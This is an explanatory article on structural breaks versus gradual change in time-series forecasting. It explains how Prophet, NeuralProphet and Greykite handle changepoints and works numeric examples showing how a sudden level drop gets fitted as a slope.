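# Structural breaks and gradual trend change: what automatic changepoint detection misses in forecasting, and what handles it better

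## The kinds of change a time series can undergo

A time series is a set of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly output. Analysts forecast a series by finding a pattern in its past and extending it, which works only as long as the pattern holds. Economists call it a structural break when the pattern changes on a particular date, for example because of a new law or a lockdown, and does not change back. In other series the pattern shifts a little each year, so no single date marks the change.

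Many forecasting programs, such as Facebook's open-source Prophet, now search for changes automatically. Most of them look only for bends in the trend line, but a series can change in other ways, and each kind of change implies a different future path for the series.

Forecasters usually start by splitting a series into parts. The lecture slides in University of Cyprus' *EPL428 12 PROPHET* (2024) give the split that Prophet uses:

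y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the measured value at time t. The trend g(t) is the non-repeating movement, the seasonality s(t) is the pattern that repeats weekly or yearly, h(t) is the effect of holidays, and e(t) is noise, which is whatever the other terms don't explain. For an ice-cream shop, the trend might reflect the town's growth and the seasonality the summer peak, while a drop in sales on a wet Saturday in July would be noise. The formulas below describe only the trend.

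### Five kinds of change

A straight trend has the form g(t) = a + b·t, where a is the starting level and b is the growth per period, and the series can change at some date T.

A level shift is a sudden, lasting jump:

g(t) = a + b·t + w·S(t), where S(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onward

In a permanent level shift, the line moves by a fixed amount, w, and then runs parallel to its old path. After a bridge introduces a toll, for example, traffic may drop in the first week and stay lower, but keep growing at the old rate. The SAS manual page *Detecting Outliers* describes this kind of shift with a variable of zeros and ones.

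In a slope change the growth rate alters but the line stays connected:

g(t) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero until T and then grows by d each period, so growth per period changes from b to b + d, but the series itself doesn't jump. Packt's *Automatic trend changepoint detection*, from a handbook on Prophet, gives the example of a website whose daily user count starts to grow faster after it releases a new feature.

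After a temporary shock the series returns to its earlier path:

g(t) = a + b·t + w·r^(t − T) from T onward, with r between 0 and 1

Here r is the share of the effect that survives from one period to the next. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, recommend r = 0.7 when searching for shocks that fade, which leaves about 17% of the effect after five periods. They also point out that the effect lasts a single period when r = 0 and never fades when r = 1, which makes the shock a level shift. A storm that shuts a shop for a day is an example of the r = 0 case.

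Gradual change replaces the fixed level with one that moves all the time:

a(t) = a(t − 1) + u(t), where each u(t) is a small random step

A household's electricity use changes roughly this way as appliances wear out and children grow up. The growth rate b can change in the same way.

Finally, a series may switch between a few regimes, each with its own level:

g(t) = m₁ or m₂, with a fixed chance of moving from one to the other each period

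In regime switching, a series moves between recurring states, as when a factory runs sometimes on one shift and sometimes on two. Economists apply the same idea to recessions and expansions. While a regime lasts, it looks just like a level shift, but the old level may return.

Some changes do not affect the trend. In *Structural Breaks*, a lecture on forecasting, Hansen (2012) estimates that the error variance in a model of US GDP fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards. Such a change need not alter the forecast, but it does alter the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. On these figures, the interval should be about 40% narrower after 1983.

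### A fall from 100 to 80

Suppose a museum had about 100,000 visitors a year for a decade, with no trend, and then 80,000 last year. Its director wants a forecast for next year. The figures below are in thousands.

If last year was a one-off, the forecast is 100. If the shock fades at Chen and Liu's rate, a shortfall of 14 remains next year and the forecast is 86. A level shift gives a forecast of 80. A slope change gives 60, because the trend has been falling by 20 a year since the last normal year.

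Under gradual change, the director treats the fall as part noise and part real movement, in proportions that depend on the size of the yearly steps relative to the noise. If the steps have about 0.13 times the variance of the noise, the best estimate of the level moves 30% of the way toward each new figure, so it is now 94. The forecast for every later year is also 94, because each step is as likely to go up as down.

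For the regime reading, suppose older records show several spells near 80, when part of the building was shut. Say a low year is followed by another low year 75% of the time, and a normal year by a low one 10% of the time. After a low year, the next year's forecast is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 85. This averages two outcomes, neither of which is near 85, so the director would do better to plan for 80 and 100 separately.

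| Reading of the fall | Forecast for next year | Forecast for the third year |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | 100 | 100 |
| Gradual change | 94 | 94 |
| Fading shock | 86 | 93 |
| Recurring regime | 85 | 90 |
| Level shift | 80 | 80 |
| Slope change | 60 | 20 |

The director cannot tell from the visitor numbers which row is right. Chen and Liu derive the estimated size of a one-off outlier, a fading shock and a level shift when each falls on the last observation, and the three estimates are identical. They conclude that it is impossible to tell the type of a disturbance at the end of a series from the data. They do not consider slope changes, but the same difficulty applies, since a line that bends after the last normal year also passes exactly through 80. For now the director has to rely on other knowledge. A flooded gallery suggests a temporary shock, and a permanent rise in ticket prices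 suggests a level shift. Next year's count will help if ordinary yearly swings are small compared with 20.

The readings also differ in how much data they use. SAS's *Using Predictor Variables* warns that when a forecaster models a change as a step, the average level before the step has no influence on the forecasts. The museum's forecast of 80 is therefore based on a single year. If yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5, the estimated level has a typical error of 5, compared with about 1.6 for the ten-year average used for the forecast of 100.

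*Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) examines ARIMA models, a standard family that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors. Untreated level shifts and fading shocks made the models' point forecasts considerably less accurate. The loss of accuracy depended partly on how long the change occurred before the forecast origin (the last date whose data the forecaster may use).

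### What "changepoint" and "structural break" mean

Much confusion about these changes comes from vocabulary. In forecasting software, "changepoint" usually means a change in slope. Facebook's Prophet documentation, *Trend Changepoints*, describes potential changepoints as dates when the program lets the trend's growth rate change. The museum's level shift is not a changepoint in that sense.

Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, use a much broader idea. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, deal with any abrupt change in the parameters of a model. They note that econometricians tend to speak of "break-points" and statisticians of "change-points", and they use the two words interchangeably. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

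y(t) = β·x(t) + δⱼ·z(t) + u(t)

where j numbers the stretches of time between breaks and u(t) is the error. The coefficient β stays the same throughout, while δ takes a new value in each stretch. What kind of break this is depends on what z(t) stands for. If z(t) is simply the constant 1, each break is a level shift. If it contains both a constant and time itself, the level and the growth rate can both change, and nothing forces the two pieces of trend to meet. Prophet's changepoint is the special case in which they must.

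The word "slope" is also ambiguous. Boldea and Hall concentrate on changes in "slope parameters", by which they mean regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable responds to another. One of their examples is the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to slack in the economy. Many studies have found that the curve has flattened, and an econometrician would call this a slope change. A Prophet user would take "slope change" to mean that inflation had begun to rise or fall at a different rate.

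In a third vocabulary, level shifts count as "outliers". Chen and Liu use the word this way, as does some software, although most people would take an outlier to be a stray point. According to SAS's *Outlier Detection*, one of the package's procedures searches for one-off outliers by default, but for level shifts only if the user turns on a separate option. An analyst who reads that a program detects changes automatically should therefore check which changes it can represent before trusting it to catch the jump after a lockdown.

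### Often and small, or rarely and large

If the director allowed the museum's true level to take any value in any year, the model would fit every past figure perfectly, leaving no noise, but it would be useless for forecasting. The director therefore has to restrict how the level may move, and the data alone cannot supply that restriction. *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) contrasts forecasters who believe that parameters move often, by small amounts, with those who believe that they move rarely, by large ones.

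The first belief leads to methods that choose the path of the level a(t) by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y(t) − a(t))² + λ · Σ (a(t) − a(t − 1))²

The first part rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes the square of each step, with weight λ. A single jump of 20 therefore adds a penalty of 400λ, while ten steps of 2 add only 40λ. A method of this type will turn a jump into a slope whenever the loss of fit is small enough. The second belief leads to a fixed penalty for each change, whatever its size. A jump of 20 then counts once and ten steps of 2 count ten times, so the single jump has the lower total penalty.

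Mistaking an abrupt change for a gradual one, or the reverse, leads to poor estimates. Vansteenberghe simulated 500 quarters of data in which one coefficient dropped from 0.45 to 0.10 at quarter 300. The smooth method used later data to estimate earlier values, so it spread the drop over roughly a decade on each side, and its estimates began to fall years before the actual change. A short rolling window, which uses only the most recent observations, reached the new value within the length of the window, but its estimates were noisy.

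The opposite mistake appears in simulations from *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024), where a parameter drifted smoothly and also jumped twice. Two common criteria for counting breaks, BIC and KT, often reported false extra breaks, especially in longer samples. A third criterion, LWZ, which penalises additional breaks more heavily, found the two real breaks in almost every simulated series of 200 observations or more in one of the designs. Overcounting therefore depends partly on the choice of criterion, but a forecaster with real data can't check that choice against the true number of breaks. Vansteenberghe regards the choice between the two beliefs as an economic judgment first and a statistical one second. The museum example suggests why, since news of a price rise is better evidence for a jump than eleven yearly totals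 are.

### Did it change, when, and what now?

Hansen divides the subject into three problems: detecting breaks, estimating their dates and forecasting after them. The division is useful because solving one does not solve the others.

An analyst can correctly detect that a series changed but misdate the change. Boldea and Hall give the example of testing for a break at a date chosen in advance, such as the arrival of a new central bank chairman. A significant result may come from a change at another date, possibly unrelated to the chairman.

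Even a real break, correctly dated, does not always call for a new forecast. If the museum had lost 2,000 visitors a year instead of 20,000, against ordinary swings of 5,000, the director would do better to keep using the ten-year average. Starting again from one year's count would remove an error of about 2,000 but risk one of about 5,000. Boot and Pick (2019) built a test around this trade-off in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* and applied it to a large collection of US economic and financial series. They found that a standard break test indicated two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting.

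## How automatic changepoint detection works in forecasting software

Prophet lets the trend change slope at a set of evenly spaced dates and penalizes each change, so that only changes that clearly improve the fit remain. It does not run a statistical test for breaks. Two later open-source programs, NeuralProphet and LinkedIn's Greykite, use variations on this design. Exponential smoothing, a much older method, has no changepoints and instead revises the trend a little with each new observation.

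### Prophet's trend equation

Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, the paper that introduced Prophet, write the trend as

g(t) = (k + a(t)ᵀδ)·t + (m + a(t)ᵀγ)

The first bracket is the slope at time t, and the second is the intercept, the height at which the current line would cross t = 0. The slope starts at k and the intercept at m. Each candidate changepoint j has a date sⱼ, a slope change δⱼ and an intercept change γⱼ. The list a(t) holds a 1 for every candidate date that has passed by time t and a 0 for the others, so a(t)ᵀδ is the sum of the slope changes up to time t.

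Suppose a café has 100 customers a day in week 0 and gains 2 each week. In week 10 an office block opens nearby, and the café then gains 5 each week. Here k = 2, m = 100, s = 10 and δ = 3. If only the slope changed, the new line would be 5t + 100, which gives 150 customers a day in week 10, while the old line gives 120. The extra 30 appear because the new line applies the higher growth rate to the ten weeks before the office block opened.

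Prophet removes the jumps at changepoints by setting γⱼ = −sⱼδⱼ, which here is −10 × 3 = −30. The new line is then 5t + 70, which passes through 120 in week 10, where the old line ended.

| Trend | Week 9 | Week 10 | Week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changes, intercept does not | 118 | 150 | 155 |
| Slope and intercept both change (Prophet) | 118 | 120 | 125 |

Putting the value of γⱼ into the equation gives a simpler form:

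g(t) = m + k·t + Σ δⱼ·max(0, t − sⱼ)

This is the formula for a slope change from the previous section, repeated for each candidate. Prophet never estimates γⱼ, because the date and the slope change determine it. To represent a jump of size w, the model would need γⱼ = −sⱼδⱼ + w, but it has no parameter w. If the slope stays the same at a candidate date, δⱼ and γⱼ are both zero and the trend line continues unchanged.

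Prophet therefore assumes that the slope of the trend can change abruptly but its level cannot jump. Such a trend is continuous. People often call it "smooth", but it has a corner at every changepoint. The package page for Facebook's *Prophet* describes the program as robust to "shifts in the trend", which is best read as changes in slope. The restriction applies only to the trend term, so the forecast as a whole can still jump if the user adds a holiday or a step variable.

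Prophet has two other built-in trends. In the logistic trend, growth slows as the series approaches a ceiling, and Taylor and Letham again adjust the offset so that the segments join. But the user supplies the ceiling, and a sudden change in it would move the curve immediately. The flat trend is constant. For any other shape, Facebook tells users to edit the source code, and its documentation links to a contributor's step-function trend as an example.

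### How Prophet decides where to bend

By default, Facebook's Prophet places 25 candidate changepoints at even intervals over the first 80% of the data. In three years of daily figures, they fall about five weeks apart. Prophet places none in the last 20%, so that it has a reasonable amount of data for estimating the final slope and does not mistake late fluctuations for a new trend. LinkedIn's *Changepoints*, a guide to Greykite, which can also run Prophet, notes that with three years of data this leaves 7.2 months after the last candidate. If growth changes during those months, Prophet can only change the slope of the whole final segment or treat the change as noise. The user can widen the range, for instance to the first 90% of the data.

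The user can also replace the candidates with chosen dates. Prophet then allows the slope to change only on those dates, under the same penalty. If the user enters the first day of a lockdown, the trend can bend on that day but still cannot jump.

The penalty comes from a prior distribution, a statement of which slope changes are plausible before the program has seen the data. Taylor and Letham use a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with density

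p(δⱼ) = (1/2τ)·exp(−|δⱼ|/τ)

It has a sharp peak at zero, so it favours no change, but its tails are heavy enough to allow an occasional large one. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and leaving aside the seasonal terms, the most probable trend is the one that minimises

Σ (y(t) − g(t))² / 2σ² + (1/τ)·Σ |δⱼ|

The second sum is an L1 penalty, meaning a penalty on absolute size. Each extra unit of slope change adds 1/τ to the penalty, however small the change already is. If a bend improves the fit by less than this per unit, its best value is zero. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it would leave a small bend at nearly every candidate changepoint. According to Facebook, most of Prophet's candidates go unused.

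The squared penalty of the previous section favours many small changes, while a fixed penalty per change favours a single large one. The L1 penalty lies between them, giving one change of 20 the same penalty as ten changes of 2. Prophet therefore does not inherently favour one sharp bend over several small bends in the same direction, and a cluster of neighbouring changepoints may represent a single event.

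The default value of τ is 0.05. Prophet divides the series by its largest value and measures time as a fraction of the history, so for a three-year series that peaks at 1,000, a slope change of 0.05 means 50 units over three years, or about 17 a year. The average size of a draw from this Laplace distribution is τ, so the prior implies an average slope change of about 17 a year, up or down, at each candidate. Facebook's examples also show τ = 0.5, or about 170 a year, which gives a much more flexible trend, and τ = 0.001, or a third of a unit a year, which gives a nearly straight line. As τ approaches zero, the trend becomes a single line with slope k, which this prior does not penalise.

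Because of this scaling, the default setting can be stricter for one series than for another with identical movements. A change of 20 units becomes 0.2 in a series that peaks at 100, but only 0.02 in one that peaks at 1,000, so the penalty for the same bend is ten times smaller in the second series. Since version 1.1.5, users have been able to scale by the range of the data instead.

These settings are unlikely to change, because Facebook has had Prophet in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released in August 2026, and plans no new features. The current version, 1.5.0, dates from 5 October 2026, and the release notes list no new type of trend since the flat one in 2020. R users may have older code, because Duong, Taylor and Letham (2026) released version 1.1.7 of *prophet* in R's main package archive in January.

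### How Prophet simulates future bends

Prophet's central forecast extends the last slope in a straight line. For the prediction interval, the program simulates many possible futures in which the slope goes on changing as it did in the past. If the history has T observations and S changepoints, each future period has a probability S/T of a new slope change. Prophet draws the size of that change from a Laplace distribution with scale

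λ = (1/S)·Σ |δⱼ|

which is the average size of the past changes. With 1,000 days of history and 25 candidates, the chance is 2.5% a day, so a typical 200-day simulation contains about five new bends. The program adds ordinary noise and reads the interval off the spread of the simulated paths.

A bend affects every later period, so the uncertainty grows faster than the horizon. Under this scheme, the standard deviation of the simulated trend rises roughly with the horizon to the power 1.5, so doubling the horizon nearly triples it. Taylor and Letham suggest using the width of the forecast intervals to spot overfitting. A larger τ always brings the trend closer to past data, but it also produces larger past bends, which make the intervals much wider.

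Taylor and Letham call the assumption that the future will resemble the past in this way "fairly strong", and they do not expect the intervals to have exact coverage. Suppose a series had one large slope change of 0.5, and the other 24 candidates went unused. Averaging over all 25 candidates gives a λ of 0.02, so Prophet simulates frequent tiny slope changes instead of rare large ones. The simulated changes contribute only about 8% as much variance per period as the single real change did, so the interval is too narrow for a user who thinks such a change could happen again.

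Prophet's trend simulation also cannot generate jumps in level, whatever the value of τ. This is a limitation if a shop that has been through one lockdown wants its forecast interval to allow for another.

### Why designers keep the line connected

Taylor and Letham give little justification for the connected trend. They say they choose γⱼ to make the function continuous, and they motivate changepoints with growth at Facebook, where a new product can greatly change the growth rate in a region. This reasoning suits a running total, such as the number of registered users. A launch changes how quickly people join but doesn't remove existing users, so the total should not jump. The reasoning suits daily sales or museum visits less well, because a new law can halve them overnight.

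*A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (Hosseini, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which describes Greykite, also treats the trend as a continuous function of time, representing long-term growth without seasonal effects or short-term fluctuations. It justifies straight segments with a theorem that piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function. The theorem does not apply to a trend with a jump, because such a trend is not continuous.

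The restriction also has a statistical justification. Letting the line jump as well as change slope would add two parameters per changepoint instead of one. If the trend could jump at the last candidate changepoint, only the data after that date would determine the final level and slope, on which the forecast entirely depends. Because the line must connect, earlier data also help determine where the last segment begins. This makes forecasts more stable when the level did not jump, but biases them when it did.

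### NeuralProphet and Greykite

NeuralProphet keeps Prophet's division into trend, seasonality and events, and can add neural networks. Its trend is connected by default, but a "discontinuous" option allows arbitrary jumps at each changepoint. In Prophet's notation, this means estimating γⱼ freely. The documentation describes the option as "not a conventional trend" and intended only for advanced users.

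By default, NeuralProphet spaces 10 candidate changepoints over the first 80% of the history, which puts them nearly three months apart in three years of data. The closest candidate to a lockdown could easily be a month away, and the trend would then jump on the wrong day. A user who knows the lockdown date can enter it as a candidate.

NeuralProphet also applies no penalty to slope changes by default, so it fits a separate slope to each of the 11 segments. NeuralProphet's *Tutorial 2* says that the program automatically detects changepoints, and then shows it using all 10 on an energy dataset. The word "detects" overstates what the program does, because it set the dates before analyzing the values. Using 10 changepoints under these settings is therefore not evidence that growth changed 10 times.

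Greykite does more to select dates. Its procedure, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, has four main steps:

1. Average the data over longer periods, for example from days to weeks, so that a short holiday does not look like a change in trend.
2. Place many candidates at even intervals, and leave out any in a period that the user has closed, such as the last few months.
3. Fit the slope changes together with a yearly seasonal pattern, using a penalty called the adaptive lasso.
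4. Where two selected dates are too close together, drop the one with the smaller change.

The plain L1 penalty pulls large, real slope changes toward zero along with the false ones. The adaptive lasso addresses this by multiplying each |δⱼ| by its own weight, for instance one divided by the size of a first rough estimate. If the rough estimates of two slope changes are 4 and 0.1, the weights are 0.25 and 10. The penalty per unit is then 40 times as large for the doubtful change as for the clear one, so the program can remove the doubtful change without shrinking the clear one much. This depends on the rough estimates being sensible. Hosseini and colleagues also limit their claim to properly chosen weights, which they say avoid over-shrinking.

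The results still depend heavily on settings. LinkedIn's *Changepoint Detection* uses the example of eight years of daily views of the Wikipedia page on Peyton Manning, an American football player. The default settings yield 23 changepoints. Using weekly averages, fewer candidates, a fixed penalty strength, a more detailed seasonal pattern and no candidates in the last fifth of the data reduces the number to 15. LinkedIn prefers the second result because it looks better on the plot. That is a reasonable way to explore data, but it does not show which changepoints are real.

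Greykite can also look for level shifts. LinkedIn's reference documentation lists an optional "shift detector", off by default, which identifies level shifts and turns them into explanatory variables that the program includes while it selects the slope changes. For a shift on a known date, users can instead supply their own growth function to apply from a changepoint onward. LinkedIn's guide advises choosing a function that equals zero at the start, to keep the trend continuous. A function that always equals 1 would go against that advice and produce a pure level shift.

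| Default setting | Prophet | NeuralProphet | Greykite's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| Part of the history they cover | First 80% | First 80% | All of it |
| Penalty on slope changes | L1, τ = 0.05 | None | Adaptive L1, strength chosen by cross-validation |
| Way to let the trend jump | Edit the source code | "Discontinuous" option | Shift detector |

The latest releases are Greykite 1.1.0, according to its package page, and NeuralProphet 0.9.0, according to the package tracker DepScope. The standard template in LinkedIn's Greykite has included automatic changepoint detection since July 2022, according to its release notes (LinkedIn, 2023), so users may be running it without having chosen to.

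### L1 trend filtering

L1 trend filtering is the same idea without a limited set of candidates. It gives the trend a separate value x(t) in every period, and chooses those values to minimise

Σ (y(t) − x(t))² + λ·Σ |x(t + 1) − 2x(t) + x(t − 1)|

Here λ is the weight on the penalty, unrelated to the λ in Prophet's simulations. The expression between the bars is the change in slope at time t. For the café's 118, 120 and 125 customers, it is 125 − 240 + 118 = 3, the rise in weekly growth from 2 to 5. It is zero when the three values lie on a straight line. The L1 penalty sets most of these terms to zero, so the trend is a series of straight segments with occasional bends. Prophet's trend would be the same if every period were a candidate changepoint and the model had no seasonality or holidays.

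This method lets the trend bend in any period, so the trend can fall from 100 to 80 in a single step by bending sharply down and then back. The penalty for this is 40λ, compared with 4λ for a descent spread over ten periods, so the method will often fit a jump as a gradual slope.

The choice of penalty determines the shape of the fitted trend. Penalizing |x(t) − x(t − 1)|, the change in level, produces flat stretches separated by jumps. This method, called total variation denoising, could represent the museum's sudden fall directly, but it would turn steady growth into a staircase. Penalizing the squared changes in slope instead gives the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which economists use to separate trends from business cycles. Its trend bends slightly in almost every period and looks smooth.

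### The local linear trend and exponential smoothing

The local linear trend has no list of candidates. Both its level ℓ(t) and its slope b(t) can move in every period:

y(t) = ℓ(t) + e(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + b(t − 1) + u(t)

b(t) = b(t − 1) + v(t)

Here e(t) is noise, while u(t) and v(t) are random shocks to the level and the slope. Prophet's trend has no equivalent of u(t), which moves the level without changing the slope. This shock could in principle be any size, but the model usually assumes that the shocks are normally distributed with a constant variance, which makes large jumps almost impossible. With the figures assumed for the museum, the level's typical yearly step is about 1,800 visitors, and a fall of 20,000 is eleven times that. The model will therefore treat most of such a fall as noise at first.

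Holt's method, the form of exponential smoothing that allows for a trend, turns this into a simple updating rule:

ℓ(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·(ℓ(t − 1) + b(t − 1))

b(t) = β·(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t − 1)) + (1 − β)·b(t − 1)

The new level is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, and the new slope is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the previous slope. The forecast for h periods ahead is ℓ(t) + h·b(t). The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean faster adjustment.

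In the museum example, attendance is in thousands of visitors, and the method starts with a level of 100, no trend, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. After one year at 80, the level falls to 94 and the slope to −0.6, so the next forecast is 93.4. If attendance stays at 80, the forecasts after the following years are 88.4, 84.6, 81.8 and 79.8, so they take five low years to reach the new level. They then drop to about 76.5 before recovering, because the method treats part of the fall as a downward trend. A higher α would shorten the delay but also make the forecasts react more to ordinary good and bad years.

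Prophet fits one curve to the whole history and gives the newest and oldest observations equal weight. NeuralProphet's default weighting counts the newest observations twice as heavily as the oldest. Exponential smoothing favours recent data much more strongly. With α = 0.3, an observation's direct weight in the level falls by 30% each period. This improves forecasts after a lasting change but makes them worse after a temporary one. Taylor and Letham compared four automatic methods, including exponential smoothing, on daily counts of events created on Facebook. All four overreacted to the year-end dip, an error Taylor and Letham attribute to poor modelling of yearly seasonality. The comparison covers a single series and comes from Prophet's designers, but the risk applies to any method that updates quickly without accounting for a dip that recurs every December.

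## Why a sudden jump is drawn as a slope

A connected trend line can drop to a lower level only by sloping down and then levelling off, which takes two bends in opposite directions. Under Prophet's default settings, the slope can last for months even if the real fall took one day. A user who had started from Prophet's trend equation described this problem in *Piecewise Models with Multiple Change Points*, a thread on the forum of the statistical language Stan. The series often jumped, but the fitted line smoothed over the jumps, and the user wanted steps instead.

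The effect on the forecast depends mainly on when the jump happens. If plenty of data follow it, the central forecast is usually good but the prediction interval is much too wide. If it happens near the end of the data, the forecast continues the slope and can be badly wrong.

### A drop in the middle of the data

Suppose a shop has 1,000 days of sales figures. It sells 100 items a day on average until day 500, when a competitor opens next door, and 60 a day from then on. There is no trend or seasonal pattern, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

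In Prophet's scaled units, where roughly 100 items and 1,000 days each count as 1, the drop is Δ = 0.4 and the noise is σ = 0.05. If the trend falls along a ramp lasting w days, its slope on the ramp is −1000Δ/w. The line has to bend down by that amount at the start and up by the same amount at the end. Prophet charges 1/τ per unit of slope change, so

penalty = 2Δ·1000/(τw)

A short ramp is steep and therefore has a high penalty, but a long ramp fits the data badly. If the ramp is centred on day 500, its error grows from zero at either end to Δ/2 at the drop. The average squared error along it is Δ²/12, so the total over w days is Δ²w/12. Prophet divides squared errors by 2σ², which gives

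misfit = Δ²w/(24σ²)

The sum of the two is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2Δ·1000/(τw²) + Δ²/(24σ²) = 0, so w² = 48σ²·1000/(τΔ)

With the default τ of 0.05, w² is 6,000 and the ramp lasts about 77 days. If the noise is 10 instead of 5, the ramp lasts about 155 days. Its length is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the square root of the drop, so doubling the drop shortens the ramp by only 29%.

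The fitted trend therefore starts to fall around day 461 and levels off around day 539. The residuals (actual sales minus fitted sales) form a sawtooth, climbing to about +20 on day 499, dropping to −20 on day 500 and then climbing back to zero. A real decline over 77 days would not produce this pattern.

The formula treats the noise as known, but Prophet estimates it, and the ramp's own errors raise the estimate. This lengthens the ramp further, to about 95 days with noise of 5 and 172 days with noise of 10. The formula also allows a bend on any day, while Prophet's 25 candidate changepoints are 32 days apart, so the ramp can start and end only on days such as 448, 480, 512 and 544. Lastly, the formula assumes that the trend is flat on both sides of the ramp. The penalty tilts both sides slightly downward, because this makes the bends smaller, but here the tilt is less than 0.001 items a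 day.

### Smoothers that move before the break

The fitted trend starts falling 39 days before sales do, because Prophet fits the whole curve at once and the low sales after day 500 pull down the fitted line before that day. An analyst could easily conclude that customers had begun to leave before the competitor opened. This happens with any two-sided smoother, a method that estimates each point from data on both sides of it.

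Vansteenberghe's smoothed estimates of the simulated drop from 0.45 to 0.10, for example, started to fall about ten years early. The Kalman smoother, a common alternative, treats the coefficient as a random walk. Vansteenberghe ran both methods on a related example with matching settings and got the same path, apart from rounding error, so using the Kalman smoother instead would not remove the early fall.

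The reason is easiest to see for a smoother that estimates a level. Away from the ends of the data, the estimate is a weighted average whose weights shrink by a constant factor φ with each period of distance. For an estimate j periods before a break, the share of the weight that falls on data from after the break is

φ^j/(1 + φ)

For Vansteenberghe's drop with φ = 0.95 per quarter, the estimate for five years before the break puts 18% of its weight on data from after the break, so it is about 0.39 instead of 0.45. For the last quarter before the break, the share is 49% and the estimate is about 0.28. The real calculation is more complicated because the simulated coefficient multiplies a variable that also moves.

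A one-sided smoother uses only past data, so it can't move before the break, but it reacts late. With the same φ, five years after the break it has covered only 64% of the drop. Vansteenberghe recommends two-sided estimates for describing history and one-sided estimates for forecasting.

The distortion stays near the break. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* put a break halfway through simulated series and then ignored it in estimation. Estimates close to the break on either side had large errors, and their confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. Estimates 5% of the sample away from the break improved as the series grew longer. But in samples of realistic size, even breaks small enough to be harmless in theory, given unlimited data, made the intervals miss the true value more often.

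### A drop near the end of the data

Now suppose the competitor opens on day 850. Prophet's last candidate changepoint is at about day 800, so the trend can bend down before the drop but can't level off after it. The slope after its last bend continues into the forecast.

As a first approximation, fix the line at 100 on day 800 and fit the rest by least squares. Let x be the number of days since day 800. Sales are then 100 up to x = 50 and 60 from there to x = 200, so the best slope is

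b = Σ x·(y − 100) / Σ x² ≈ (−40 × 18,750) / 2,666,667 ≈ −0.28

The line falls by 0.28 a day. It reaches 44 on day 1,000, when the shop is selling 60. It falls to 16 by day 1,100, and the forecast is below zero by day 1,156.

The penalty on slope changes hardly helps. In Prophet's units the slope is about −2.8, and the penalty shrinks it by σ²/(τ·Σx²), or about 0.02, which raises the forecast for day 1,100 by about half an item. Lowering τ to 0.001 would raise that forecast to about 44, but it would also stretch the ramp in the first example to roughly 550 days.

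Earlier candidates make more difference. A line that bends at the candidate at about day 768 fits the data better than one that bends on day 800. It falls by 0.23 a day and gives a forecast of about 25 for day 1,100. That is closer to 60, although the bend now comes 82 days before the drop.

Prophet's 80% interval for day 1,100 runs from about 16 to 34, well below 60. It is narrow because the fitted history contains only one moderate bend. The interval therefore doesn't show that the forecast is unreliable, but a plot of the fit does. By day 1,000 the fitted line is about 12 items below the level of sales, and most of the last 55 residuals are positive. An analyst should distrust any forecast that starts well away from the latest data.

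### Intervals that expect more bends

With the drop on day 500, the central forecast is fine because the trend has levelled off at 60. But the interval is far too wide, because Prophet bases the size of its simulated future bends on the average size of past ones.

The two bends at the ends of the ramp each measure about 5.2 in Prophet's units. Averaged over 25 candidates, this gives λ ≈ 0.41. With S candidates and T days of history, the variance of the simulated trend h days ahead is approximately

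(S/T)·2λ²·h³/(3·T²)

Here 2λ² is the variance of a single simulated bend. Adding the ordinary noise gives these 80% intervals:

| Days ahead | Prophet's interval | Correct interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |
| 200 | 60 ± 18 | 60 ± 6 |
| 300 | 60 ± 33 | 60 ± 6 |

The ramp also raises the noise estimate. Prophet estimates future noise from the residuals of the fit, according to the documentation for Vangja, another forecasting package. The sawtooth around day 500 raises that estimate from 5 to about 6.

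Temporary disturbances have the same effect. Facebook demonstrates this by corrupting a block of data on visits to the Wikipedia page for the R programming language. Prophet could fit the bad values only by changing the trend, so its forecasts then allowed for trend changes of similar size in future. Packt's *Correcting outliers that cause wide uncertainty intervals* uses the example of a hypothetical bug that capped the recorded likes on National Geographic's Instagram posts at 100,000 for a year. The central forecast barely moved, but the uncertainty intervals became much wider.

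Facebook advises deleting the bad values, since Prophet can handle gaps. This works for faulty data, but the low sales after day 500 are correct and the forecast depends on them. Deleting only the 77 days around the drop would remove the sawtooth, because the ramp could then cross a stretch with no data, but the two bends and most of the excess width would remain.

Other features make the intervals too narrow. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of the program's documentation, notes that the default interval leaves out uncertainty about the seasonal pattern, and that including it requires a slower fitting method. An interval of reasonable width may therefore result from two errors that offset each other.

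### A false yearly pattern

The shop's sales have no seasonal pattern, but Prophet fits a yearly one by default once the data cover two years. This yearly pattern can absorb some of the error that the ramp leaves.

The time of year when the competitor opened occurs three times in the data, around days 135, 500 and 865, but only the middle occurrence has the sawtooth. A yearly pattern has to be the same every year, so it can at best match the average of the three, which is a third of the sawtooth, or about 7 items at most. Prophet's default yearly curve is too smooth to follow the sudden switch on day 500, which reduces this to about 5. The exact share may differ because Prophet fits the trend and the seasonal pattern together.

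The forecast then includes a rise of about 5 items two weeks before day 1,230, the next anniversary, and a dip of about 5 two weeks after it. Prophet's component plot, which shows the trend and each seasonal pattern separately, shows this as a narrow bump followed by a dip. An analyst can check whether such a pattern is real by plotting each year's residuals separately. In this example, the false pattern leaves small errors in the opposite direction around days 135 and 865.

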